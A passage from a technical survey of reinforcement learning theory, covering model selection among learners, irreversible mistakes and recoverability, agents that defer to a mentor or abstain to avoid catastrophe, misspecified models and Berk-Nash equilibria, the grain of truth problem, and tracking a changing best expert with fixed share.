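These figures don't rank the methods, because the bounds guarantee different things. The Bayesian bound holds only on average over the prior, which must be correct, whereas the other two hold in each environment. Corral requires stable learners and bounds expected regret, while D³RB's regret is measured against what a learner achieved in the actual run. In Pacchiano and colleagues' 2023 experiments, Corral had higher regret than D³RB, even though its bound is lower here.

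The constants also matter. Corral's proof multiplies the $d^2$ term by $10\ln T$, which turns 1,600 units into about 147,000. *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* (Marinov and Zimmert, 2021) gives a bound with small explicit constants for a related selector. In this example, the bound is about 3,800 units, or 2,200 if the designer knows the coefficient in advance. This bound also requires stable learners.

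### Why some price is unavoidable

Even if the best learner has almost no regret, a selector generally can't guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Pacchiano and colleagues credit this result to 2020 work on selectors that rely on observed rewards. The selector can't reliably tell nearly equal learners apart in the time available, just as an agent can't with levers whose payouts are nearly equal. The limit doesn't apply if the bad learners are worse by a margin that doesn't shrink as $T$ grows.

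Marinov and Zimmert prove a further limit for learners that use larger and larger sets of policies, each containing the one before. Ideally, a selector would match EXP4's regret, which is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln|\Pi|}$ for a set $\Pi$ and $K$ actions, on every set at once, so that it would learn quickly if a small set was good enough. Instead, the designer has to choose a number $C$, and the regret for each set is then of order

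$$\max\Big\{C, \frac{\ln|\Pi|}{C}\Big\}\sqrt{KT},$$

leaving out a factor of $\sqrt M$ that appears in the upper bound. The lower bound matches up to logarithmic factors.

With two actions and 10,000 steps, separate copies of EXP4 would have regrets of about 141 on a small set with $\ln|\Pi| = 1$ and 1,414 on a large set with $\ln|\Pi| = 100$. If the selector guarantees 141 for the small set, the formula gives 14,100 for the large set, which is more than the total reward. With $C = 5$, the regrets are 707 for the small set and 2,828 for the large one. With $C = 10$, both are 1,414, so the selector gains nothing when the small set is sufficient.

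This trade-off explains why the coefficient appears squared in most of the bounds. EXP4's coefficient for a set is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|}$, so with $C = 1$ the formula is proportional to the square of that coefficient. For environments with fixed probabilities, the lower bound covers only selectors that, like EXP4, choose a policy without using the current situation. No comparable lower bound is known for regret averaged over a prior, so Bayesian selectors may still be able to achieve a linear dependence on $d$.

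### Choosing a state representation

An agent may also have to choose how to summarise its history. A robot's state could be its latest observation, its last two observations, or its location and whether it has picked up a key. Each candidate is a function from histories to states. If the function is suitable, the environment behaves as a Markov decision process. Otherwise, situations that call for different actions can map to the same state, and a learner that relies on the function may lose reward forever.

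The designer can run one learner for each representation and let a selector choose among them. Maillard and Munos developed an early version for bandits whose rewards depend on the history through one of several known models, each of which sorts histories into classes. Singla and colleagues report that its regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, and Corral improved the rate to $\sqrt T$. Both bounds use the actual-history yardstick, which leaves out the effect of an action on later states.

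For Markov decision processes that restart after every episode, regret balancing can treat an episode as one step. Regret again grows as $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is now the number of episodes, provided the learner with a suitable representation achieves that rate on its own. But if a learner's coefficient is proportional to the number of states in its representation, doubling that number doubles the learner's own regret and quadruples the $d^2$ term.

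The coefficient is roughly $S\sqrt A$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions, as in the bound for UCRL2. With 10 states and two actions it is about 14, and the learner alone would average a loss of 0.01 after about 2 million episodes. With 16 candidate representations, the regret-balancing bound falls to the same average loss after about 10 billion episodes. If the unsuitable representations lose a fixed amount per episode, the selector can drop them, and the $d^2$ term no longer matters in the long run.

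Without restarts, one learner's actions determine the state in which the next one starts, so these episode-based guarantees no longer apply. RLPA handled this problem by assuming that the best policy could recover from any state with limited loss of reward, but a learner that is still exploring may not be able to do so.

### Experiments with deep reinforcement learning

Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, tested D³RB on agents that use neural networks. In four Atari games, D³RB chose among three networks of different designs, all trained with DQN, a method that learns to predict the future reward of each action. At the start of every episode, it picked one network to play that episode and learn from it. The table shows the share of episodes each network received. The second network performed best when trained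 alone.

| Game | First network | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Asterix | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Pong | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

The selector reached about the same reward as the best network trained alone, although it spent 42% to 59% of the episodes on the other two. Balancing gives each learner a share of the steps proportional to $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the learner's coefficient, which spreads training widely when there are many candidates. With one learner of coefficient 2 and fifteen of coefficient 4, the best learner would get only 21% of the steps.

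In a second test, on three simulated control problems, six selectors chose among five step sizes, from 0.01 down to 0.000001, for PPO, a method that adjusts a policy in small steps. D³RB and ED²RB collected the most reward. UCB led at first but levelled off, because it had settled on a step size that was best early in training and explored too little to find the ones that later became better. The reward curves in both tests are averages over only three random seeds, so small differences between selectors mean little.

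Afshar and Pacchiano also analyse using identical copies to guard against a bad start. If a single training run fails with probability 0.3, at least one of four independent copies succeeds with probability above 99%. But the selector's regret bound is then several times that of a single successful run.

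## Irreversible mistakes

Every method so far incurs some early losses to earn more later. This fails if the agent can't recover from a single wrong action. In Poland and Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, one expert always prays and the other always curses. An agent that keeps praying stays in heaven and earns a reward of 1 per step. A single curse sends it to hell, where it earns nothing from then on.

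In a second environment, cursing keeps the agent in heaven and praying sends it to hell. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a pair like this to show that no agent can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than time, even with only two possible environments.

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent prays on the first step. It has observed nothing yet, so $p$ is the same in both environments. In the first it curses with probability $1-p$ and loses everything, and in the second it does so with probability $p$. Its regrets over $T$ steps therefore satisfy

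$$R_1 \ge (1-p)\,T, \qquad R_2 \ge p\,T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \max(R_1, R_2) \ge \frac{T}{2}.$$

Over 10,000 steps, every agent loses at least 5,000 units in one of the two environments. This minimum loss grows with more options. Suppose there are 16 possible first actions, and each is the only safe one in one of 16 environments. In at least one environment, the agent then chooses the safe action with a probability of at most 1/16, so it loses at least 9,375 units there.

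This proof holds even though one of the two experts is perfect in each environment. Each expert's first advice is the same in every environment, so the agent can't use it to tell which environment it is in. Full feedback doesn't help either, because the agent sees what the other action would have earned only after it has acted.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual approaches to irreversible mistakes into three groups. Some assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, some give it prior knowledge, and others let it ask for help.

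### What counts as recoverable

Leike and colleagues call an environment $\nu$ recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi^*}\big[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_\nu^{\pi}\big[V_\nu^*(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for $\nu$, and $V_\nu^*(h_{<t})$ is the highest expected discounted reward still available. The formula compares two agents that both play optimally from step $t$ onwards, one of which also played optimally before then, while the other followed the worst possible policy. In heaven and hell the difference is always 1. In environments where the difference shrinks to zero, posterior sampling has regret that grows more slowly than time, provided the discounting is suitable.

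The condition concerns the value an agent can still obtain, not whether it can return to where it was. If a robot must choose between two one-way doors that lead to equally good rooms, it can never undo its choice, but it loses no value whichever door it takes.

Conditions on Markov decision processes usually concern which states the agent can reach or return to, and papers use the word "ergodic" for different conditions. Hutter's version, described earlier, requires that some policy visits every state infinitely often. Leike and colleagues use a stricter version, which requires that the agent returns to its starting state whatever policy it follows. A building whose doors never lock meets the first condition but not the second, because a robot could stay in one room forever. The weakly communicating condition is weaker, since it also allows states that the agent is bound to leave for good,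 such as an entrance hall with a one-way exit. It is enough for recoverability if the process has finitely many states and the agent's horizon keeps growing.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have regret proportional to time, because discounting makes it short-sighted. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and nothing afterwards, and another gives 0.5 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first has a normalized discounted value of 0.65 and the second 0.5. The agent therefore takes the first, and over 10,000 steps it receives a total reward of 10 instead of the 5,000 it would have received from the second.

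Ryabko and Hutter define value-stable environments without discounting. After any $k$ steps, however bad, an agent that knows the environment must be able to return to the optimal level of reward while losing an amount of reward that grows more slowly than $k$, apart from an arbitrarily small loss per step. Late mistakes may therefore lose more reward than early ones. For example, an environment in which recovery takes $\sqrt k$ steps is value-stable. But with the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ used earlier, those steps carry about 39% of the remaining weight, however late the mistake, so the environment isn't recoverable under that discounting.

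### An exit that the agent never uses

Poland and Hutter also describe a version of heaven and hell in which an agent that is in hell at step $t$ can return to heaven by praying for $t$ steps in a row. This environment isn't value-stable, because the reward lost during recovery grows as fast as $t$. It also isn't recoverable if the agent's horizon grows more slowly than time, which is a condition of the regret theorem for posterior sampling.

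The praying expert would still escape hell. For example, if it took over at step 10,000, it would be back in heaven at step 20,000. But Poland and Hutter report that their algorithm, Follow or Explore, almost surely ends up in hell forever.

The reason is its exploration rate. If both experts are in the pool with equal weights, the algorithm explores about 900 times between steps 10,000 and 20,000, and about half of those trials put the cursing expert in charge. The chance that the cursing expert is never put in charge during those steps is below one in $10^{190}$. Each curse restarts the count of prayers, and the agent then needs more of them than before.

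The algorithm also gets no evidence that praying is worthwhile. Its blocks are one step long at this stage and always remain far too short to reach the exit, so praying and cursing both earn nothing in every trial.

An agent that explored for the first 100 steps and then always prayed would be back in heaven by step 200 at the latest, so it would lose at most about 200 of the 10,000 units.

### Why asymptotic optimality gives no protection

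An agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments can't stop experimenting. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every computable plan of $m$ steps infinitely often from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The proof assumes that the agent isn't in "heaven", where its expected future reward approaches the maximum.

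Suppose the agent has carried out the plan $n-1$ times and never completes it again. Now consider another environment, identical to the true one until someone completes the plan for the $n$th time, after which every reward is 1. This environment is computable and fits everything the agent has seen. Whenever the agent is one step away from completing the plan, that step would be worth 1 there, and the agent settles for less. If this happens infinitely often, the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in that environment. (An induction on the length of the plan shows that the agent does keep coming within one step.)

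If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and infinitely many attempts are certain to destroy it. The agent can avoid this only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that no recognisable opportunity for it keeps recurring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call such an agent incapacitated, because an agent with any real power in the world normally has the power to destroy itself. They prove a similar result for weak asymptotic optimality, but only for situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

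The theorem depends on the class of environments being huge. A designer with 16 hand-written environments can leave out the ones in which the $n$th attempt leads to heaven, and the agent then has no reason to try everything. But asymptotic optimality doesn't require such an agent to avoid traps, since an agent already in a trap counts as optimal.

### Relying on the prior

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives an example in which a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a prior probability of 1/2 of never giving a reward; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.59, so the agent should explore early. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action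 never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

Such an agent does well when the designer judges it by regret averaged over the prior. Suppose the environment in which praying leads to hell has a prior weight of 0.001. An agent that always prays has an average regret of 10 units over 10,000 steps, although it loses all 10,000 in the unlikely environment. In general, if the two environments have weights $w$ and $1-w$, the lowest possible average regret is

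$$\min(w,\,1-w)\;T.$$

The regret averaged over the prior is small, but it still grows in proportion to time. It disappears only if the prior gives one of the environments zero weight, which leaves the agent unprotected if that environment is the true one. Averaging therefore changes how much regret the designer will accept more than it changes what the agent can achieve.

Kosoy argues that assuming prior knowledge is reasonable for any task people can already do, since they have the knowledge it requires. The difficulty is getting that knowledge into the algorithm. Designers can either write it down formally or have a person available while the agent learns. The second method suits knowledge that is partly intuitive.

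### Deferring to an adviser

Unlike an expert, an adviser knows something about the true environment. In the heaven and hell example, an adviser who always takes the safe action solves the problem in one step. The agent lets the adviser act first, sees it pray, and rules out the environment in which praying is fatal.

Kosoy extends this to $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both a finite Markov decision process and the adviser's behaviour in it. The adviser must never take an action that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run, and in every state it must have a probability of more than $\epsilon$ of taking an optimal action. The agent works as follows:

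1. Draw a hypothesis from the current belief and follow its optimal policy for a fixed interval, as in posterior sampling.
2. Before each action, check whether every hypothesis still on the list gives the adviser some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, take it.
3. Otherwise, let the adviser act, and update the belief on the adviser's action as well as on its result.
4. Discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

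The check works because the adviser never takes a fatal action, so no action it might take is fatal. The check also limits the number of delegations. If the drawn hypothesis is true and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the adviser takes the action after about ten delegations on average, which rules out every hypothesis under which it would never take that action. If the adviser does not take the action, the drawn hypothesis becomes less credible. The remaining danger is that the agent discards the true hypothesis by bad luck.

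For a discount factor $\gamma$, the share of the available reward that the agent loses is at most

$$C\Big(N^6 \ln N\,\big(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon} + A\big)(\bar t + 1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

in each of the $N$ environments, once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Here $A$ is the number of actions, $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\bar t$ is roughly the cost of a non-fatal mistake, in steps' worth of reward. The number of delegations grows only as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. With 16 hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\bar t = 10$ and $C = 1$, the bound falls to 10% of the reward only when $1/(1-\gamma)$, the time scale of the discounting, reaches about 61 trillion steps. As with MERL, the result shows that learning is possible but doesn't predict how long it takes.

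The adviser doesn't have to be skilled. In a bandit without traps, the agent can learn to pull the best lever even if the adviser pulls levers at random. But the adviser must never take a fatal action. If it has even a tiny chance of taking one, and every hypothesis assigns it that chance, the agent will treat the action as safe. The hypotheses must also include a correct description of the adviser.

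Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, Mentee, drops the restriction to finite Markov decision processes. It holds beliefs about all computable environments and about a countable set of policies that its mentor might be following. It normally takes the Bayes-optimal action. It explores much as Inq does, except that it defers to the mentor to choose the exploratory actions. The probability of deferring tends to zero, and in the long run Mentee's expected future reward is at least as high as if the mentor took over.

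A test of Mentee used a 10-by-10 grid where about a fifth of the squares held traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and three other learners, Inq, posterior sampling and BayesExp, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

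Mentee's mentor has to explore safely and follow a policy in the agent's set, but it can be far from optimal. The guarantee is limited because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's own history. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself through a bad generalisation when it isn't exploring, and a mentor who took over after that would do no better. Plaut and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work with mentors, including a 2020 paper by Cohen and Hutter. Where that work guarantees reward, it measures performance relative to the agent's past errors.

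### Asking for help less and less often

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study survival instead of reward in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action it would take. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. The agent never observes these payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's survival probability minus its own. The goal is for both the regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help to tend to zero as runs get longer.

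The agent has to be able to apply an answer to similar inputs. If $\mu(x, a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ for input $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, Plaut and colleagues assume that

$$\big|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

For instance, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the designer of the environment divides this range into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action. With $L = 1$, a wrong action has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns the correct action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on half of them. Its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor is certain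 to survive. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any agent whose questions become rare tends to 1.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when some policy in the class is always right. For a class of 16 policies that choose between two actions, the dimension is at most 4, because a learner that follows the majority of the remaining policies eliminates at least half of them with each mistake.

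The algorithm runs a version of Hedge on the class and occasionally queries the mentor at random to update the weights. Before acting, it also checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action for a similar enough input, and queries the mentor if not. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the damage from each. When each input consists of $n$ numbers, total regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors.

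Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues add reward to the model and allow Markov decision processes with traps and infinitely many states. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and is in control throughout, which is the standalone yardstick with the mentor as the expert. They split the regret into two parts:

- The first is the difference between what the mentor's actions earn in the mentor's own states and what they would earn in the agent's states.
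- The second is the difference, in the agent's states, between the mentor's actions and the agent's.

The actual-history comparison measures only the second part. To bound the first, suppose the agent's choices have a total probability $\delta$ of leading somewhere the mentor's would not. Even if every such departure is ruinous, the expected loss is at most $\delta T$. So if the agent makes $\delta$ tend to zero, its regret grows more slowly than $T$.

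The bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers describing a state | Regret, and questions asked, after 1,000,000 steps | Steps until the average loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 316,000 | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 534,000 | $10^{44}$ |

If each state is described by ten numbers, the agent may have to ask on more than half of the first million steps, because it starts with no data and its questions have to cover the whole space of states. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would help a lot. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody can yet provide for complex inputs.

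The mentor must answer before the agent acts and follow a fixed policy from the known class. That policy may be suboptimal, and the agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor enters a trap, the agent may follow it without incurring regret. Kosoy's agent approaches the optimum, but it needs an adviser who never makes a fatal mistake.

### Doing nothing when no adviser is available

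Because a person can't supervise every deployed system, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a safe option. At each step the agent sees an input $x$ and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows a ready-made policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to do well on one familiar input, $x = 0$, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs.

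Trying everything once can now lead to infinite expected regret. This happens, for example, to an agent that always acts on the first step when the inputs' average distance from 0 is infinite and the reward of acting is $1 - L\|x\|$.

Caution doesn't help if every input is far from the familiar one. Suppose all the inputs in a run of 10,000 steps lie at distance 10,000 from it, with $L = 1$. Acting might earn 1 every time, or it might lose 9,999 every time. The agent learns nothing by abstaining, so the probability $q$ that it ever acts is the same in both cases. Its regret is at least $10{,}000\,(1-q)$ in the first case and $9{,}999\,q$ in the second, so one of them is at least about 5,000, as in heaven and hell.

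Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where it hasn't already observed that acting is harmful. The region is larger for longer runs. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than time, although the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The designer must know one action that is safe in every environment, and the heaven and hell example has no such action.

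## When no expert fits, or the best one changes

Most of the guarantees for reactive environments apply only if the designer's list includes the true environment. These include the guarantees for the Bayes-optimal policy, the Bayesian control rule, posterior sampling, the optimistic agents and Kosoy's delegating agent. The bounds for the Bayes mixture under logarithmic loss, Hedge, EXP3, EXP4 and Follow or Explore hold for any sequence of observations, but they only guarantee that the agent does about as well as its best expert.

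A guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best expert is of little use when every expert is poor. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the best of 16 equally weighted experts always gives heads a probability of 1/2. Over 10,000 steps, this expert loses 6,931 nats and the mixture loses at most 6,934. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) points out that the mixture also never does better than its best expert, because an average can't exceed its largest term. A forecaster who gave heads a probability of 0.9 would lose about 3,250 nats.

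### A wrong model that fits everything the agent sees

For an agent that acts, a wrong list can do more harm than this. The agent's belief moves towards the candidate that best predicts the history its actions have produced, but that candidate's policy may not earn the most reward. Suppose there are two levers and two candidate environments, and both candidates are wrong. The table gives the probability that each lever yields a reward of 1.

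| | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Candidate A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Candidate B | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The expert for A always pulls left and the expert for B always pulls right. With equal prior weights, posterior sampling usually pulls the right lever a few times and finds that it pays more often than expected. This doesn't change the odds, because A and B gave that lever the same probability of paying. Each left pull adds 0.19 nats of evidence for A on average, so the odds typically pass 1,000 to 1 after about 36 left pulls. The agent then almost always pulls left, and A predicts those results perfectly. A is wrong only about the right lever, which the agent now rarely pulls. The agent loses 0.3 per step, or nearly 3,000 units over 10,000 steps. EXP3, given the same two experts and no models, loses at most about 167.

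If candidate B gave the right lever a probability of 0.8, each pull of that lever would be evidence for B. The agent could then settle on either candidate, depending on its luck in the first few dozen pulls.

Economists have a name for such resting points. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, as Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define it, the agent's policy is optimal given its belief, and its belief includes only the candidates that fit best. For a single agent with policy $\pi$ in a true environment $\mu$, the misfit of a candidate $\nu$ is

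$$K(\pi,\nu) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,D\big(\mu(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,\nu(\cdot\mid a)\big),$$

the relative entropy for each action, weighted by how often the agent takes it. An action the agent never takes has zero weight, so a candidate can be arbitrarily wrong about it. "Always left" with full belief in A meets both conditions, with a misfit of zero.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour settles, it settles on such an equilibrium. They assume that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, believes the environment is unchanging and maximises only its next reward.

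More exploration doesn't always solve the problem. In one of their examples, a monopolist charges either 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price, for revenue of 68, and 2 at the high price, for revenue of 20. The monopolist assumes that sales equal $a - bx$ at price $x$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5, but the true line has $a = 42$ and $b = 4$. If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price, for revenue of 100, so switching looks better. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting line makes the low price look better. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 one time in 36. It keeps observing sales at both prices but still believes that the two prices bring in the same revenue, because no line it considers fits the data better.

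A wrong model can also be harmless if it is right about the comparison on which the decision depends. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who faces a progressive tax but believes that every extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate. The worker's estimate of that rate matches the true average marginal rate at the chosen level of effort, so the worker puts in the right amount of effort. A worker who mistakes the average tax rate for the marginal one works too much.

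### Environments that contain other learners

Even a very large class can exclude the true environment if that environment contains another agent of the same kind. AIXI's class contains all programs, but AIXI is incomputable, so an environment with a second AIXI is generally outside the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

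The grain of truth problem takes its name from a theorem of Kalai and Lehrer. They proved that if players in a known repeated game act Bayes-optimally, and each gives the others' actual policies positive prior weight (a "grain of truth"), they eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium. The problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal responses to beliefs about that class.

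It is easy to find small classes of policies that contain the best response to any belief about an opponent from the same class. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class consists of all policies that cooperate until a fixed step or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. If the designer adds tit-for-tat to this class, the best response can fall outside it.

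The solution by Leike and colleagues uses a reflective oracle, an idea from *Reflective Oracles* (2015). The oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. The program may also consult the oracle, so it could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly $p$. In this example, it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

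With such an oracle, an agent can find its best action without simulating opponents who are simulating it. Suppose actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have values $V_\alpha$ and $V_\beta$ between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability $(1 + V_\alpha - V_\beta)/2$ and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. If the values are equal, the oracle's random answer breaks the tie. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore a program with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class, which also contains every computable policy.

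A grain of truth doesn't ensure good play when the players don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, where the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they differ. The first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds, but could win them all by exploiting the pattern. Both players are Bayes-optimal under dogmatic priors that lead them to expect endless punishment for any change. Players who use posterior sampling avoid this failure, because the new class includes them and so the earlier result for games applies.

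*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* gives a proof for Bayes-optimal players in known repeated games, which the 2016 paper had not fully worked out. It also explains why earlier impossibility results don't apply. Foster and Young had shown that adding a small random number to every payoff makes exact ties almost never occur. Rational players then don't randomise, so in matching pennies they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. This doesn't apply to the new class because the class is countable and can't accommodate arbitrary real-valued payoffs. The argument is correct, but it means that the paper's result depends on exact ties, which seem fragile outside mathematics.

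A more practical objection is that all the players must consult the same oracle. The paper concedes that this critical assumption is hard to justify, but suggests it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A program can approximate some reflective oracles, but nobody can tell how long the approximations will take to converge.

### When the best expert changes

Sometimes there is a good expert at every moment, but which expert is good changes over time. A Bayes mixture adapts slowly to such changes. If an expert has fallen 500 nats behind the leader, it must gain 500 nats on the leader before its weight catches up.

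Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced a simple remedy called fixed share. After the usual Bayesian update, the agent takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of every expert's weight and divides it equally among all $N$ experts:

$$v_i \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,v_i + \frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

With 16 experts and $\alpha = 0.001$, no weight falls below 1/16,000 after this step. An expert that becomes the best then needs to gain at most about 9.7 nats on the leading expert to match its weight. The step adds a few operations per expert.

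Fixed share is equivalent to a Bayes mixture over all possible sequences of experts, in which the agent considers a change at each step with probability $\alpha$. Its regret against any one sequence is therefore at most the logarithm of one over that sequence's prior weight. For $k$ changes in $T$ steps, this gives

$$(k+1)\ln N + k\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + (T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the running example with ten changes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound is about 110 nats, compared with 2.8 for a Bayes mixture when the best expert never changes. About 30 of the 110 nats come from not knowing which 11 experts to follow, and the other 79 from not knowing when to switch.

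The extra loss from allowing switches is small compared with the loss avoided when switching greatly improves the predictions. Suppose 11 experts take turns predicting well, each for about 909 steps. Each expert gives the observed outcome a probability of 0.9 during its turn and 0.5 otherwise. The best single expert then loses about 6,400 nats, so the ordinary mixture loses at least as much. Fixed share loses at most about 1,160 nats.

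Koolen and de Rooij consider it a drawback that $\alpha$ must be chosen in advance, because the penalty for a poor choice grows in proportion to time. The table shows the bound for 16 experts and 10,000 steps.

| Switching rate $\alpha$ | Ten changes | No changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 124 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 110 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 177 | 103 |
| 0.1 | 1,106 | 1,056 |

In this example, a rate ten times too low adds 14 nats of loss, while a rate ten times too high adds 67, so a designer who is unsure should lean towards a low rate. Koolen and de Rooij also describe versions that lower the rate over time or learn it from the data.

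If the agent has to choose actions instead of blending forecasts, Hedge's inequality can be applied to sequences of experts in the same way. With the learning rate tuned for ten changes, the regret bound is about 740 units out of 10,000, compared with 118 for a single best expert. The agent must still see every expert's loss, and the environment must not react to the agent.

### Experts that arrive during the run

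If the original list of models is inadequate, a human operator may be able to add to it. Yang-Zhao and colleagues study an agent that receives new models of the environment while it is running. Their method, DynamicHedge, gives weight to a new model with no record by treating it as if it had made the same predictions as the agent up to that point. With 16 models of equal initial weight, a seventeenth then starts with 1/17 of the total, however long the agent has been running. From then on, the agent's total log loss exceeds the new model's by at most $\ln 17$, or about 2.8 nats.

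When computing resources run out, the agent drops an old model for each new one. Their theorem compares the agent with a sequence of models that switches only to newcomers. The squared errors in the agent's estimates of future reward add up to at most

$$4kH^3 r_{\max}^2 \ln M,$$

where $k$ is the number of switches, $H$ the planning horizon, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward and $M$ the number of models seen so far. With 10 switches, a horizon of 10, rewards up to 1 and 26 models, this is about 130,000. Over 10,000 steps, the typical error can then be as large as 3.6 on a scale of about 10. The theorem also draws the histories from the models in the sequence, so in effect it assumes that one of the current models is always true. It limits errors of prediction, which is not the same as limiting lost reward.

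The experiments covered a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a taxi that collects and delivers passengers on a small grid, and an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people. In the epidemic, the agent could do nothing, vaccinate or quarantine. Every 4,000 steps, a new model replaced the one with the lowest weight. The new model had already trained on the preceding 4,000 steps and used a larger share of informative features.

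In the taxi and epidemic problems, DynamicHedge did far better than two methods based on decision trees. It also improved faster than a version that gave each new model the low weight of the model it replaced. In rock-paper-scissors, one of the tree methods was more stable, probably because two features are enough to describe the opponent, whereas each new model disturbed DynamicHedge's weights. The results are averages over five runs.

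No human took part in these tests. The experimenters designed the newcomers to be better, so the results show that the agent can use good advice, but not that people can supply it. Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach shifts a huge part of the learning to the human expert.

### Guaranteeing the worst case within a set

Another response is Kosoy's infra-Bayesian approach, in which a model can specify some parts of the environment exactly and leave others open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. The designer can describe the movement of objects fairly well with fixed probabilities, but can only give a range of possible behaviour for the people in the house, and that range may depend on what the robot did before.

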